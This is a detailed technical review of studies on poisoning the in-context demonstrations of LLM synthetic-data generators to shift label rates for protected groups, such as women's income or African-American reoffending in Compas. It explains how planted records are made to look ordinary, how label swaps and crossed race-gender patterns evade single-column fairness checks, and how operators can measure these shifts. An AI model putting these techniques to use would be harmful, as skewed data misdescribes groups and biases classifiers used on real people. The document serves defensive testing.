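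*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows that the finding has limits even for classification. The models read eight short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", each labelled "dog" or "cat", and then labelled a new one. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", six small models labelled dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. When the labels were assorted nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

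Liu considers the nonsense result inconsistent with Bayesian accounts in which the model infers a hidden task, because varied nonsense should provide no evidence about the task. Whether it does depends on which tasks the prior allows. If the prior allows tasks with made-up labels, eight examples with such labels are good evidence that the ninth label will be made up too.

A classifier receives a text and chooses a label for it, and the text is usually enough to determine the label. A generator writes the whole record, so it also determines how often each label occurs. Assigning random labels to examples from two equally common classes breaks the link between text and label, but each label still appears on about half of the examples. Planting positive records among the examples changes how often the positive label occurs, and a test of classification accuracy can miss the effect of this change.

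*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) measured both how well GPT2-XL judged film reviews and the proportion of positive labels among reviews it generated. The researchers prompted the model with four labelled reviews, in every mix from all positive to all negative. Its ability to rank positive reviews above negative ones hardly depended on the mix, with an AUC that typically exceeded 95. The model then wrote 100 new reviews after each prompt, and the researchers averaged the probability of a positive label. That average shifted towards whichever label was in the majority among the four examples. It stayed above 50% for every mix except four negatives, which reflects the model's prior towards positive labels. GPT2-XL is tiny by current standards, but the experiment shows that a model can judge individual records well and still generate the wrong proportions.

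The research on random labels is relevant to attacks against a single group. To raise the high-income rate among women only, an attacker needs the generator to pick up the link between sex and income in the demonstrations, and random labels destroy links of that kind. If the generator picked up only overall frequencies, planting high-income women would make it produce more women and more high incomes, but it would spread the extra high incomes over the men as well. Only measurements on generated tables can show whether a generator picks up the link or just the overall frequencies.

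## Measuring overall shifts and shifts confined to one subgroup

Recasens and colleagues used generated census records to test whether a generator learns the link between sex and income or only the overall frequencies. Their generators did learn the link, though some were better than others at limiting the change to women's records. An operator can repeat the test on most pipelines.

### The procedure

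1. Generate records from the usual prompt with no demonstrations.
2. Put k of those records back into the prompt as neutral demonstrations and generate again. The output of this second run is the reference distribution.
3. Change one property of the demonstrations in steps, such as the share of Black people, and generate a dataset at each step.
4. Plot the property's value in the output against its value in the demonstrations and fit a straight line. The gradient is the propagation slope. A slope of 0 means that the change had no effect, and a slope of 1 means that the output moved point for point with the demonstrations.

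Step 2 separates the effect of the altered records from the effect of a longer prompt in a different format. This resembles contextual calibration, in which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured a prompt's bias by giving the model an input with no content.

An invented example shows how much the neutral prompt matters. With no demonstrations, 4% of a generator's records describe Black people. With 80 of the generator's records as demonstrations, the share is 10%. The operator then changes race to "Black" in 20, 40 and 60 randomly chosen demonstrations.

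| Demonstrations changed | Black share of demonstrations | Black share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10% |
| 20 | 28% | 28% |
| 40 | 52% | 46% |
| 60 | 76% | 64% |

Each 24-point step in the demonstrations moves the output by 18 points, a slope of 0.75. Without the neutral run, the operator would measure from the zero-shot share of 4% and find a 60-point rise in the output for a 72-point rise in the demonstrations. That slope, 0.83, is too high because it includes the effect of the new format as well as that of the altered records. A single test can be even more misleading, because with 20 demonstrations changed, the share in the output equals the share in the prompt, which looks like perfect copying.

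Generating more rows makes each point on the line more precise, but it doesn't remove the generator's bias. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tests whether models can sample numbers from a distribution that the user specifies. It splits the error of independent requests into sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and a fixed bias, which remains however many samples the user draws. The neutral run shows the operator what the generator produces before anyone skews the demonstrations.

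One limitation is that the demonstrations in these experiments are altered versions of the generator's own records. Real records may contain combinations that the model would rarely write, so the output might follow them more or less closely than it follows the altered ones. An operator with a trusted sample (real records that no attacker has touched) can repeat steps 3 and 4 with it.

### Three experiments, three meanings of π

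Recasens and colleagues ran three versions of the procedure on the Adult dataset. They use the symbol π in all three, but it does not always stand for the share of altered records.

| Experiment | What π sets | What the researchers hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shift | The injection rate, or share of demonstrations in which they change race or gender | The other variables |
| One group's label rate | The high-income rate among the women in the prompt | Men's high-income rate, at 0.5, and equal numbers of women and men in the output |
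| Crossed groups | How strongly high incomes favour Black women and white men over white women and Black men | Equal numbers in all four groups |

In the second experiment, π = 0.5 is therefore the neutral point, where women and men have the same rate in the demonstrations. At π = 0.3, women have a lower rate than men. If 40 of the 80 demonstrations describe women, going from π = 0.5 to π = 0.8 means relabelling 12 of them, an injection rate of only 0.15. In the later tests with planted records, π is again the injection rate.

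### Overall shifts in race and gender

When Recasens and colleagues changed race or gender in a growing share of 80 demonstrations, the target group's share of Mixtral-8x7B's output rose almost linearly. With no demonstrations changed, it stayed close to the reference. The share of Black people rose linearly in all four generators, but by different amounts for the same change in the prompt. The researchers plot these slopes but don't report their values, so readers can rank the models but can't tell how much they differ.

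The slope they report for different context sizes is based on a drift score, a single number for how far a distribution lies from the reference. They calculate this score for the demonstrations and the output, then fit a line through the pairs. The results are less consistent on this measure. Qwen-70B followed gender shares almost perfectly, but its drift for race departed from a straight line. Granite-8B and Mistral-7B showed more scatter for gender, and Granite-8B was more linear for race.

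The distance between two distributions need not grow in proportion to a group's share, so the drift can follow a curve even when the share rises at a constant rate. An operator who only wants to know how a group's share responds can plot the share directly, which also shows whether it went up or down. The scatter may occur because the Adult dataset has a relationship column with values such as "Husband" and "Wife", so changing only the gender would make some records contradictory. The researchers did not test this explanation.

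### The effect of context size

In all four models, the slope rose at every step as the number of demonstrations increased from 20 to 80. The output stayed nearer to the reference with 20 demonstrations and came close to the prompt's composition with 80.

Recasens and colleagues say that larger contexts amplify the skew. The output was more skewed with a larger context than with a smaller one, but it moved towards the skew of the demonstrations and did not exceed it. An operator who shortens the prompt to weaken an attack also weakens the influence of the genuine records.

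The record-counting version of the Bayesian account makes a more exact prediction. If the model's prior is worth n records, the slope with k demonstrations is k/(n + k). A slope of 0.75 with 80 demonstrations implies a prior worth about 27 records, so the slope with 20 demonstrations should be about 0.43. The operator can measure the slope at both sizes to check whether the account fits a particular generator.

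The warning about large contexts also depends on what the attacker controls. In the experiments, the altered share stays the same as the prompt grows, so the number of altered records grows with it. If an attacker can supply only a fixed number of records, adding honest ones to the prompt weakens the attack. For example, with a prior equivalent to 27 records, 20 altered records make up 30% of all the evidence when the prompt has 40 demonstrations, but 19% when it has 80.

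The trend may also not continue far beyond 80. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models observations of made-up categorical variables and asked them to find the most common outcome, estimate the probabilities or generate new samples. When the prompt listed raw observations instead of counts, the models lost track of the frequencies as the list grew, and the researchers report that performance dropped by over 60% with longer contexts. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* also finds that, past a certain point, adding context makes samples less faithful to the target. Both papers study abstract distributions, whereas a generator may be able to follow the general look of its examples without counting them. Still, current models accept prompts with thousands of records, and an operator who uses such prompts needs to measure the slope at that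 length.

### Changing the label rate of one group

Adding high-income women to a prompt raises both the number of women in it and their high-income rate. The researchers wanted to see the effect of the rate alone, so in the second experiment they prompted the generator to write the same number of records for each gender.

As the women's rate in the demonstrations increased, the women's rate in the data generated by Mixtral-8x7B increased in proportion, while the men's rate stayed near 0.5. With 80 demonstrations, the generated women's rate followed the rate in the prompt more closely than with 20, and the gap between the genders grew faster.

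In all four models, the slope for women was much steeper than the slope for men. A generator that learned only overall frequencies would have raised the men's rate too, so each model had learned at least some of the link between gender and income.

### Spillover

Spillover is the part of a change that affects a group the attacker did not target. Here it is the change in men's generated rate while their rate in the demonstrations stays at 0.5.

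Recasens and colleagues describe the spillover as limited overall, but their results vary by model. The change stayed almost entirely among women in Qwen-70B, and little of it spread to men in Mixtral-8x7B. In Mistral-7B, a smaller model from the same family as Mixtral, they found that it spread significantly to men. These descriptions are compatible because men can shift noticeably even when the slope for women is several times as steep.

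Suppose one generator has a slope of 0.8 for women and 0 for men, and another has slopes of 0.8 and 0.2. An attacker raises the women's rate in the demonstrations from 50% to 90%.

| | No spillover | With spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Change in women's rate | +32 points | +32 points |
| Change in men's rate | 0 | +8 points |
| Change in the gap between them | 32 points | 24 points |
| Change in the overall rate, with equal groups | +16 points | +20 points |

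Spillover makes the attack less precise and easier to notice in the overall rate. It also reduces the change in SPD, because both groups' rates move in the same direction. An operator should therefore check each group's rate as well as the difference. In this example, the difference alone would understate the change among women by a quarter.

The experimental design leaves some doubt about how much spillover an ordinary pipeline would show. When one reply contains a woman's record followed by a man's, the second may depend on the first. A model might give the man a lower income for contrast, or repeat the woman's income. Requesting one record per call, with the gender specified in the prompt, would remove that possibility.

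### Does a larger model confine the change better?

Recasens and colleagues suggest that models with more capacity are more precise, and that this makes an attack with realistic false records more effective on advanced models. Their results fit the first claim. Qwen-70B, the largest of the four models, had the steepest slopes for women and very little spillover, and Mixtral-8x7B was more precise than Mistral-7B.

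But the researchers cannot separate the effect of model size from other differences among the four models, which come from three families. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B are the only pair from one family, and they differ in design as well as size. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Qwen-70B and Granite-8B come from different developers and have different training data.

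Results from other tasks are mixed. Pournemat and colleagues gave models a table of counts for 12 possible outcomes. They asked first for the most common outcome overall, and then for the most common value of one variable given the value of another. The second question is closer to what a generator must compute to raise the high-income rate among women only.

| Model | Most common outcome overall | Most common value given another variable |
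|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% correct | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% |

The 70-billion-parameter model did best, as the capacity explanation predicts. However, one of the two 7-billion-parameter models, which was trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, answered the second question almost as well as the first. In the coin-flip experiments of Gupta and colleagues, larger models did not clearly do better than smaller ones in a family that differed mainly in size. A model's training may matter as much as its size.

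A newer or larger generator may follow a skew in the demonstrations more closely, so operators should not assume that it will resist one. Measuring this takes a few runs of the existing pipeline and is worth repeating whenever the generator changes.

### Why a subgroup shift is harder to notice

If a group makes up 10% of the records and its label rate rises from 20% to 60% while nothing else changes, the overall rate rises by 0.1 × 40 = 4 percentage points. If the overall rate also started at 20%, a report on the whole dataset would show it rising to 24%, although the group's own rate had tripled.

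Whether an operator can detect a 4-point shift depends on how many trusted records they have for comparison. In 5,000 generated rows, the standard error of the overall rate (the typical size of chance variation) is about 0.6 points, so the generated data is precise enough. But if the operator has only 80 trusted records, the standard error of the rate in those records is about 4.5 points, and a 4-point shift can't be distinguished from chance.

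The group has only about eight records in the trusted sample, so the standard error is about 14 points, but the shift there is 40 points, nearly three times the standard error. Checking the right group is therefore the more sensitive test, even with so few records. It is hard to know which group to check, though, because someone who compares 50 groups of eight records each will find several large gaps by chance.

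Shifting the rate in one subgroup also requires altering fewer demonstrations than shifting the overall rate. Eight of the 80 demonstrations belong to the group, and relabelling three of those eight raises its rate by 37.5 points. Raising the overall rate by the same amount would require relabelling 30.

However, the generator may not follow eight records as closely as it follows 40. If the model's prior for each group were equivalent to 20 records, the slope would be 40/60, or 0.67, for a group with 40 demonstrations, but only 8/28, or 0.29, for a group with eight. The three relabelled records would then raise the smaller group's rate in the output by about 11 points. Recasens and colleagues balanced their group sizes, so their experiments do not show how well a shift in a very small group carries over to the output. This gap matters because operators most often want synthetic data for small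 minorities.

### Shifts that cancel out

A 4-point change in the overall rate is visible in principle. But with two protected attributes, an attacker can arrange changes that leave every single-attribute rate exactly equal.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that gives the positive label only to Black men and white women, in a population where race and gender are independent and evenly split. Half of each gender and half of each race get the positive label, so a fairness check by race or by gender alone shows no disparity, although the label depends entirely on the combination of the two.

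The same can happen to label rates in a generated dataset. In this example, the four groups are of equal size.

| High-income rate | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Men | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Both genders | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Patterns like this also arise without an attacker. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that common methods for making classifiers fairer often satisfy a constraint on each attribute but leave substantial disparities across combinations of attributes.

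In their third experiment, Recasens and colleagues used demonstrations with equal numbers of Black women, white women, Black men and white men, and requested one record from each group in every call. As π increased, they raised the high-income rate for Black women and white men and lowered it for the other two groups.

Granite-8B showed the same pattern. At π = 0, all four groups had rates of roughly 30% to 50%. As π rose, the rates for Black women and white men rose too, while those for white women and Black men levelled off or fell. The groups' rates diverged further with more demonstrations, which fits the results for gender alone. The number of records per group may again be part of the reason, since each group has only five demonstrations at k = 20 and 20 at k = 80.

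The shifts probably cancelled less completely in the output than in the design. If two groups rise and the other two level off, the overall rate goes up. For example, if all four combinations of race and gender start at 40% and end at 70%, 40%, 40% and 70%, the rates for women, men, Black people and white people all reach 55%. A check for gaps by race or gender would still show none, but a check of the overall label rate would show a rise of 15 points. An operator needs both checks, plus the rate for each of the four combinations.

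This result also contrasts with the first version of the study, from June 2025, in which Granite-8B carried a racial skew across genders, a form of spillover. The crossed pattern favours Black women and disadvantages Black men, so the model could not have produced it by applying one racial skew to both genders. How well a generator confines a shift may depend on the pattern in the prompt as well as on the model, and a single test of spillover is not enough to call a model precise.

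Anyone repeating the experiment should write a new prompt. Recasens and colleagues' published template specifies one record for each combination of race and gender, but its sample output lists a high earner and a low earner of each gender. A model that followed the sample literally would give women and men each a 50% high-income rate, whatever the demonstrations contained.

### What the attacker and the checker need to know

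An attacker who knows one protected attribute and the label can change a single group's rate. To create a crossed pattern, the attacker must also know a second protected attribute and, to keep the totals the same, roughly what the existing rates are.

The checker also needs more detailed information to detect more specific changes. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) ranks manipulations by the information a simple detector would need about the clean data. The detector needs only the original count to detect a change in the number of records, and a feature's original rate to detect a change in that feature's distribution. To detect a change in the link between two features, it needs the original frequency of each combination of their values.

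Mohus and colleagues' own attack is of this last kind. It changes the training data of image generators, a different stage from an attack on demonstrations, but the arithmetic is the same. For two yes-or-no features, the attacker adds an amount ε to the share of records that have both features and to the share that have neither, and subtracts ε from each of the two shares that have only one. The overall share of records with each feature gains ε once and loses it once, so it stays the same. In tests on two image generators, the attack changed how often chosen features appeared together but preserved the frequency of each feature.

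In a table, the attacker can do this by swapping labels. The prompt in the earlier example had 40 women, 10 with high incomes, and 40 men, 20 with high incomes. If the attacker swaps the incomes of ten low-earning women with those of ten high-earning men, the women's rate rises from 25% to 50% and the men's falls from 50% to 25%. The prompt still has 40 women and 30 high earners, so a detector that checks one column at a time would register no change, even though the gap between the genders has reversed.

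In the table with the crossed pattern (rates of 60%, 0%, 0% and 60%), no two of race, gender and income are related. A detector that compared every pair of columns would also miss the pattern, as would the association matrix distance, which works on pairs too. Only a count by race, gender and income together reveals it.

Mohus and colleagues consider a full check of joint rates infeasible, since an attacker can choose any features and the number of combinations grows quickly. That is reasonable for images, but the Adult dataset has only 14 attributes and a label, which make 105 pairs of columns and 455 sets of three, and a computer can tabulate them all in moments. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing every subgroup in a rich enough class is computationally hard in the worst case, but an operator who cares about two or three protected attributes can list the combinations. However, the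 operator usually lacks enough trusted records to know what the rate in each combination should be.

Exact cancellation is harder when the groups differ in size. Suppose that Black people make up 10% of the records and that each race is half women and half men. If the attacker raises the rate for Black women by 40 points, the rate for Black men must fall by 40 points to keep the overall rate for Black people unchanged. To keep the overall rates for women and men unchanged too, the rate for white women must fall by about 4.4 points and the rate for white men must rise by the same amount. The rates for the white groups would barely change, but the attacker would have to change the rates for two small groups drastically instead of one.

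An attacker who controls only part of the prompt can still create a crossed pattern. Suppose that honest contributors supply 56 of the 80 demonstrations, 14 from each combination of race and gender, and that half of each group has a high income. Without seeing any of these records, the attacker supplies the other 24 (an injection rate of 0.3), six from each combination, and makes all the Black women and white men high earners and all the others low earners. The share of high earners in the prompt becomes 65% for Black women and white men and 35% for white women and Black men, while the rates by race alone and by gender alone stay at 50%.

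## Testing a pipeline with plausible false records

Recasens and colleagues measured subgroup shifts by altering records that the generator itself had written. An attacker who contributes to a shared prompt has less control, because the rest of the prompt consists of other people's real records. The researchers recreated that situation in a worst-case test with 80 records per prompt. At an injection rate of π = 0.3, 24 of the records were planted and 56 were real. At π = 0.6, 48 were planted and 32 were real. The generator wrote 5,000 rows at each rate, which the researchers compared with 5,000 rows from clean prompts.

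The researchers first checked that the planted records changed the prompts more than chance would. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 clean prompts of 80 real records and calculated the statistical parity difference (SPD) of each. Under the sign convention printed in the study, planted positive labels lower the SPD. In 95% of the clean Diabetes prompts, SPD lay between +0.08 and +0.51, while the poisoned prompt at π = 0.3 had an SPD of −0.26. The gap was smaller for Compas, where clean prompts ranged from −0.35 to +0.11 and the poisoned prompts had SPDs of −0.40 at π = 0.3 and −0.36 at π = 0.6.

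### Why the planted records look ordinary

The planted records are all feature-aligned examples. In Compas, a typical record describes an African-American person who reoffends and has about five prior convictions, no juvenile felonies and a minor charge. In Adult, it describes a married American woman who earns more than $50,000, finished high school or attended some college, and works about 40 hours a week.

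The values are moderate so that a person who reads the records one at a time will find nothing wrong with them, and so that the group is the main clue to the label. If every planted woman were a high-earning surgeon who worked 70 hours a week, the generator could learn that such surgeons earn a lot, which is true and has little effect on other women. But if the planted women have ordinary jobs and hours, little except their group sets them apart from the low earners in the prompt.

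The records look less ordinary as a set than they do individually. All the planted women in Adult work between 38 and 41 hours a week, and a filter that examines the whole prompt may flag 24 records that similar.

The generator reproduces the planted profile along with the label. Recasens and colleagues plotted the features of Compas records generated by Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. As π rose, the records of African-American people increasingly had about five prior convictions and almost no juvenile offences, as in the planted records. The profile of everyone else stayed closer to its starting point but shifted slightly toward the planted one. An operator who later corrected the group's label rate, for example by deleting some of the positive rows, would still have a dataset that misdescribes the group.

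### The first version's cruder records

The attack was easier to notice in the study's first version, which Recasens and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. The planted Adult records in that version had conspicuous high-income profiles. With no injection, a classifier trained on Granite-8B's data classified 75.0% of real people correctly. Its accuracy fell to 63.1% at π = 0.4 and to 29.0% at π = 1, where every demonstration was false. An operator with some real records for testing would probably notice even the drop to 63.1%.

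The SPD figures help explain the collapse at π = 1. The gap between the groups was almost zero (0.01) because nearly everyone in the generated data had a high income. A classifier trained on such data labels almost everyone a high earner, but only about a quarter of the people in the Adult dataset are. Replacing the whole prompt therefore defeats the attacker's purpose, because it ruins the classifier and removes the disparity.

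The first version also covered two larger models, Mixtral-8x22B and Llama-70B. Their accuracies on Adult match to three decimal places at all three injection rates, probably because of a copying error, so Granite's figures are safer to use.

On Compas, the cruder attack had a larger effect on the gap between groups and a smaller effect on accuracy. With Llama-70B at π = 0.4, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.3%, while the gap in reoffending rates between African-American people and everyone else grew from 0.69 to 0.996. At that level, virtually every African-American person in the generated data reoffended and virtually nobody else did. The researchers attribute this to a strong prior in the model, which already linked race and reoffending when the examples were clean.

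In the current version, the loss of accuracy on Adult has largely disappeared. A random forest trained on Granite's data at π = 0.6 scored 0.75 in macro F1, slightly above the best score for any of the four generators with clean prompts (0.74). The ordinary profiles are a likely reason, but the two versions differ in their accuracy measures as well as their planted records. Establishing the cause would require comparing both kinds of record with the same generator and the same accuracy measure.

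### How far the label rates move

The Compas results show the disparity growing with the injection rate in all four generators. The table gives the synthetic disparity.

| Generator | No injection | π = 0.3 | π = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.19 | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.41 |
| Qwen-70B | −0.51 | −0.72 | −0.85 |

These values come from the study's main results table. Its text at one point gives Mixtral's Compas figures as Qwen's.

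In the real Compas records, about 52% of African-American people and 39% of others reoffend, an SPD of −0.13. With clean examples, Granite and Mixtral reproduce that gap almost exactly, but Qwen produces an SPD of −0.51, about four times as large. Qwen's final value of −0.85 under attack therefore reflects the model's own bias as well as the attack, which contributes −0.34.

By a rough calculation, the SPD of Qwen's output shifted nearly as far as that of its prompt, while Granite's shifted a little over half as far at both injection rates. The calculation assumes that half of the real records describe African-American people. Planting 24 false records of African-American reoffenders then raises that group's reoffending rate in the prompt from 52% to about 74%, and planting 48 raises it to 88%. The prompt's SPD goes from −0.13 to about −0.35 with 24 planted records and −0.49 with 48.

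On Adult, most of the movement came from the first 24 planted records:

- Mistral went from +0.15 to −0.18 at π = 0.3 and −0.23 at π = 0.6.
- Mixtral went from −0.17 to −0.28 and −0.33.
- Qwen went from −0.11 to −0.35 and −0.36.

Granite reached −0.59 at π = 0.6, the most extreme value of the four.

The size of the target group may explain why doubling the planted records added so little. Suppose that married American women make up 5% of the real records. A prompt with 56 real records then contains about three such women, and once the attacker adds 24 more with high incomes, at least 24 of the 27 women in the group, or 89%, are high earners. Another 24 would raise that rate only slightly. In Compas the target group is large, so the second batch can raise the rate by more.

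### What counts as a successful attack

Recasens and colleagues call an attack successful if SPD moves by more than 0.1 from its value with clean prompts. They credit this threshold to *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, a 2022 workshop paper by Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues. At π = 0.3, all four generators exceed the threshold on Adult, Compas, Diabetes and Thyroid. Mixtral barely exceeds it on Compas and Adult, where SPD changes by −0.11.

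A shift of 0.1 is a low threshold for an operator with a single fixed sample. The SPD of a clean Compas prompt can differ from the average by about 0.23 in either direction by chance. If a pipeline uses the same 80 records in every call and the generator carries over half of any skew, a clean sample can therefore move the output's SPD by more than 0.1. The researchers average out much of this variation by redrawing the demonstrations every ten calls. Operators who test their own pipelines should first measure how much SPD varies when they generate data from several different clean samples, if they have enough records. A planted sample's effect is hard to distinguish from chance unless it exceeds that variation.

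Recasens and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the change in SPD by bootstrapping. They drew rows at random from the generated data, with repeats, and recalculated the change, doing this 1,000 times. The results for Mixtral, with 95% intervals, are as follows.

| Dataset | Change at π = 0.3 | Change at π = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.20 (−0.38 to 0.00) | −0.24 (−0.41 to −0.08) |
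| Compas | −0.10 (−0.14 to −0.06) | −0.20 (−0.23 to −0.16) |
| Diabetes | −0.13 (−0.17 to −0.09) | −0.21 (−0.26 to −0.16) |
| Thyroid | −0.15 (−0.21 to −0.10) | −0.15 (−0.20 to −0.11) |

Every change is in the attacker's direction. The weakest is Adult at π = 0.3, where the interval ends almost exactly at zero.

The sizes of these changes are less certain than the intervals suggest, because they do not always match the main results. For Mixtral on Compas at π = 0.6, the main results imply a change of −0.27, which is outside the interval above. The mismatch is worse for Qwen. On Adult at π = 0.6, the interval runs from −0.82 to −0.59, but the main results imply a change of only −0.25. On Thyroid, the interval runs from −0.30 to −0.19, but the main results imply a larger change of −0.60.

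The two sets of figures may come from separate runs. If so, results vary between runs by much more than the intervals cover. The intervals also tend to be too narrow because bootstrapping individual rows treats them as independent, although about 20 rows come from each prompt. Both sets of figures agree on the direction of the effect, so it is well supported, but its exact size for a particular model and dataset is not reliable.

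### When distorted data looks fairer

On Compas, the attack widens an existing gap, so any fairness report would show the data getting worse. The same kind of attack narrows the gap on Diabetes.

| Generator | No injection | π = 0.3 | π = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-70B | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

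Diabetes is rarer among young adults, the target group, so the SPD for clean prompts is centred on about +0.29. The attacker adds false records of young adults with diabetes to the examples, which raises the young group's diabetes rate in the generated data towards the older group's, and slightly past it with Granite and Mistral.

At π = 0.6, Granite's data has lost a real medical difference between age groups, but an operator who treats zero as the goal would conclude that the data had become almost perfectly fair. The data gives a classifier weaker evidence that age is a risk factor, and its young diabetics have glucose, insulin and body-mass values that the attacker chose.

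Comparing the gap in the synthetic data with the real one doesn't always help either. Qwen's clean data exaggerates the age difference, with an SPD of 0.70 instead of 0.29. The attack lowers it to 0.20, which is closer to the real gap, so an operator who chose between the two datasets on this measure would pick the poisoned one.

The Thyroid results are similar. There, the attacker links people aged 20 to 35 with the high-risk label. The SPD of clean prompts is centred close to zero (−0.05), but generators given clean examples produced data in which the young group was labelled high-risk much less often than everyone else. Mistral's SPD was 0.44 and Qwen's was 0.39. At π = 0.3 both fell almost to zero (0.06 and 0.07), and at π = 0.6 they became negative (−0.08 and −0.21). Mixtral's SPD started at 0.14 and was already −0.09 at π = 0.3. An operator who looked only at the size of the gap would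 see a moderate attack improve all three generators' data, and would notice a problem only if the attacker raised π much too far.

The 0.1 threshold has the same weakness if an operator applies it to absolute values. Mistral's SPD on Adult went from +0.15 to −0.18, a change of 0.33 that reversed which group had the higher rate, but the absolute gap grew by only 0.03. Comparing signed values with those from clean output reveals the shift in all of these cases, if the operator has clean records.

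### A larger dataset and a plainer prompt

Recasens and colleagues repeated the test on the larger Bank Marketing dataset, using only Granite and Mixtral and again 80 demonstrations. With both generators, the absolute disparity of the generated data rose steadily with π, while macro F1 on real customers stayed fairly stable. The effect on the trained classifier's disparity was smaller and differed between generators.

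This test shows that the effect is not limited to the four datasets in the main experiments. Although the original dataset is large, the prompt is not, because the generator still reads only 80 records at a time.

The main results might also be due to the prompt, which asks the generator to mirror the examples and therefore to reproduce any skew in them. To check this, the researchers removed that request and told the model only to use its knowledge of recidivism data and produce two realistic samples. In tests on Compas with Mistral and Granite, the synthetic disparity still rose substantially with π, and macro F1 remained stable.

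Operators therefore can't rely on deleting that sentence to stop the attack. The result is consistent with the account that models learning in context respond to the examples themselves, with or without an instruction to copy them. However, the plainer prompt still introduced the records as "real examples", which encourages a model to follow them. Describing them as unverified might have a different effect. The test also covered only the two smallest of the four generators.

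### How demanding the attack is

Recasens and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a small part of the prompt, but their main tables start at 24 planted records out of 80. If 20 people contributed four records each, one person would control only a sixth as many. On Compas, 24 planted records moved Granite's SPD by 0.12. If the effect is proportional to the number of records, four would move it by about 0.02, far too little to meet the study's definition of success.

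A small target group may need fewer planted records. With only three married American women among the real records, four planted ones would outnumber them. Whether a generator would closely follow so few records is an open question, and an operator worried about a particular minority can test it by planting two, four and eight records in turn.

These experiments also test only a well-informed attacker, so it is unclear how much choosing values carefully adds to the shift in label rates. Relabelling women's records was enough to raise their high-income rate in the subgroup experiments, which suggests that the carefully chosen values matter more for avoiding notice and changing the group's profile.

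The study is also limited because neither version tested a frontier model. The November 2026 experiments by Alparslan and Nassiri and colleagues are more recent, but their models label rows rather than write new ones.

The nearest comparison with a leading model of its time is *Mitigating and Assessing Bias and Fairness* (Subah, October 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis. It used GPT-4o to generate Compas records from examples chosen in different ways, including at random and with deliberate bias. Balanced examples reduced the bias in the output, and prompts with 20 to 40 examples gave the best combination of realism and fairness. This suggests that GPT-4o's output also depends on the make-up of its examples. The experiments did not include an attacker, so they don't show how far 24 planted records would move the output.

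## Checking whether a trained classifier inherits the shift

A skewed dataset affects real people when a classifier trained on it makes skewed predictions about them. Recasens and colleagues found that this often happens, though not with every generator or every task. An operator can check for it by training classifiers on clean and on manipulated synthetic data, then testing them all on data from the same real people.

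### The procedure

1. Set aside real, labelled records for testing and keep them out of every prompt. They must include the protected attribute, even if the classifier will not use it.
2. Generate several datasets from clean demonstrations and several from manipulated ones, with a new draw of real records each time.
3. Train several types of classifier on each dataset, with the same settings throughout.
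4. Test every classifier on the real records. Report macro F1 for everyone, then the label rate, true positive rate and false positive rate for each group.
5. Compare the classifiers trained on manipulated data with those trained on clean data from the same generator.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) provide a good model for such a test in *Where to Intervene?*, although they did not study an attacker. They studied generators with differential privacy, which add noise to limit the influence of any one person's record. They gave the generators 60% of the real records, trained three types of classifier, and tested them on a separate 20%. They repeated every experiment, including the data generation, with 20 random seeds and calculated 95% confidence intervals.

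The repeats matter because results from a single classifier can be misleading. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the real Compas training data and compared their predictions for the same people. For nearly a quarter of those people, the forests split almost evenly, so the prediction depended largely on which forest was used.

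Clean synthetic data is needed as a baseline because generators harm some groups more than others even without an attacker. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AUC each group lost when a classifier learned from synthetic instead of real US survey data. With one generator, the loss was 1.2 points for white men and 2.0 for Black men. With another, it was 7.9 for white men, 8.0 for Black men and 10.4 for white women. An operator who compared a manipulated dataset only with real data would wrongly attribute these losses to the attacker.

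### The Compas results

In their main experiments, Recasens and colleagues trained a random forest on each synthetic dataset. A negative disparity means the forest predicts reoffending more often for African-American people than for everyone else. A forest trained on real data had a disparity of −0.13 and a macro F1 of 0.62.

| Generator | Disparity, clean | π = 0.3 | π = 0.6 | Macro F1, clean | π = 0.3 | π = 0.6 |
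|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | −0.12 | −0.32 | −0.29 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.35 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.43 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With Mistral's data, the gap between the groups grew from 5 to 35 percentage points, and the forest's macro F1 ended slightly higher. With Qwen's data, the gap grew from 34 to 57 points, and macro F1 did not change.

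Mistral shows the largest shift, but the forests trained on its data were barely useful. Nearly half the people in Compas reoffend, so random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.50. The forests' scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.55, partly because they had little room to fall. Qwen's case is more worrying because its forest was somewhat better than chance and its accuracy showed no sign of a problem.

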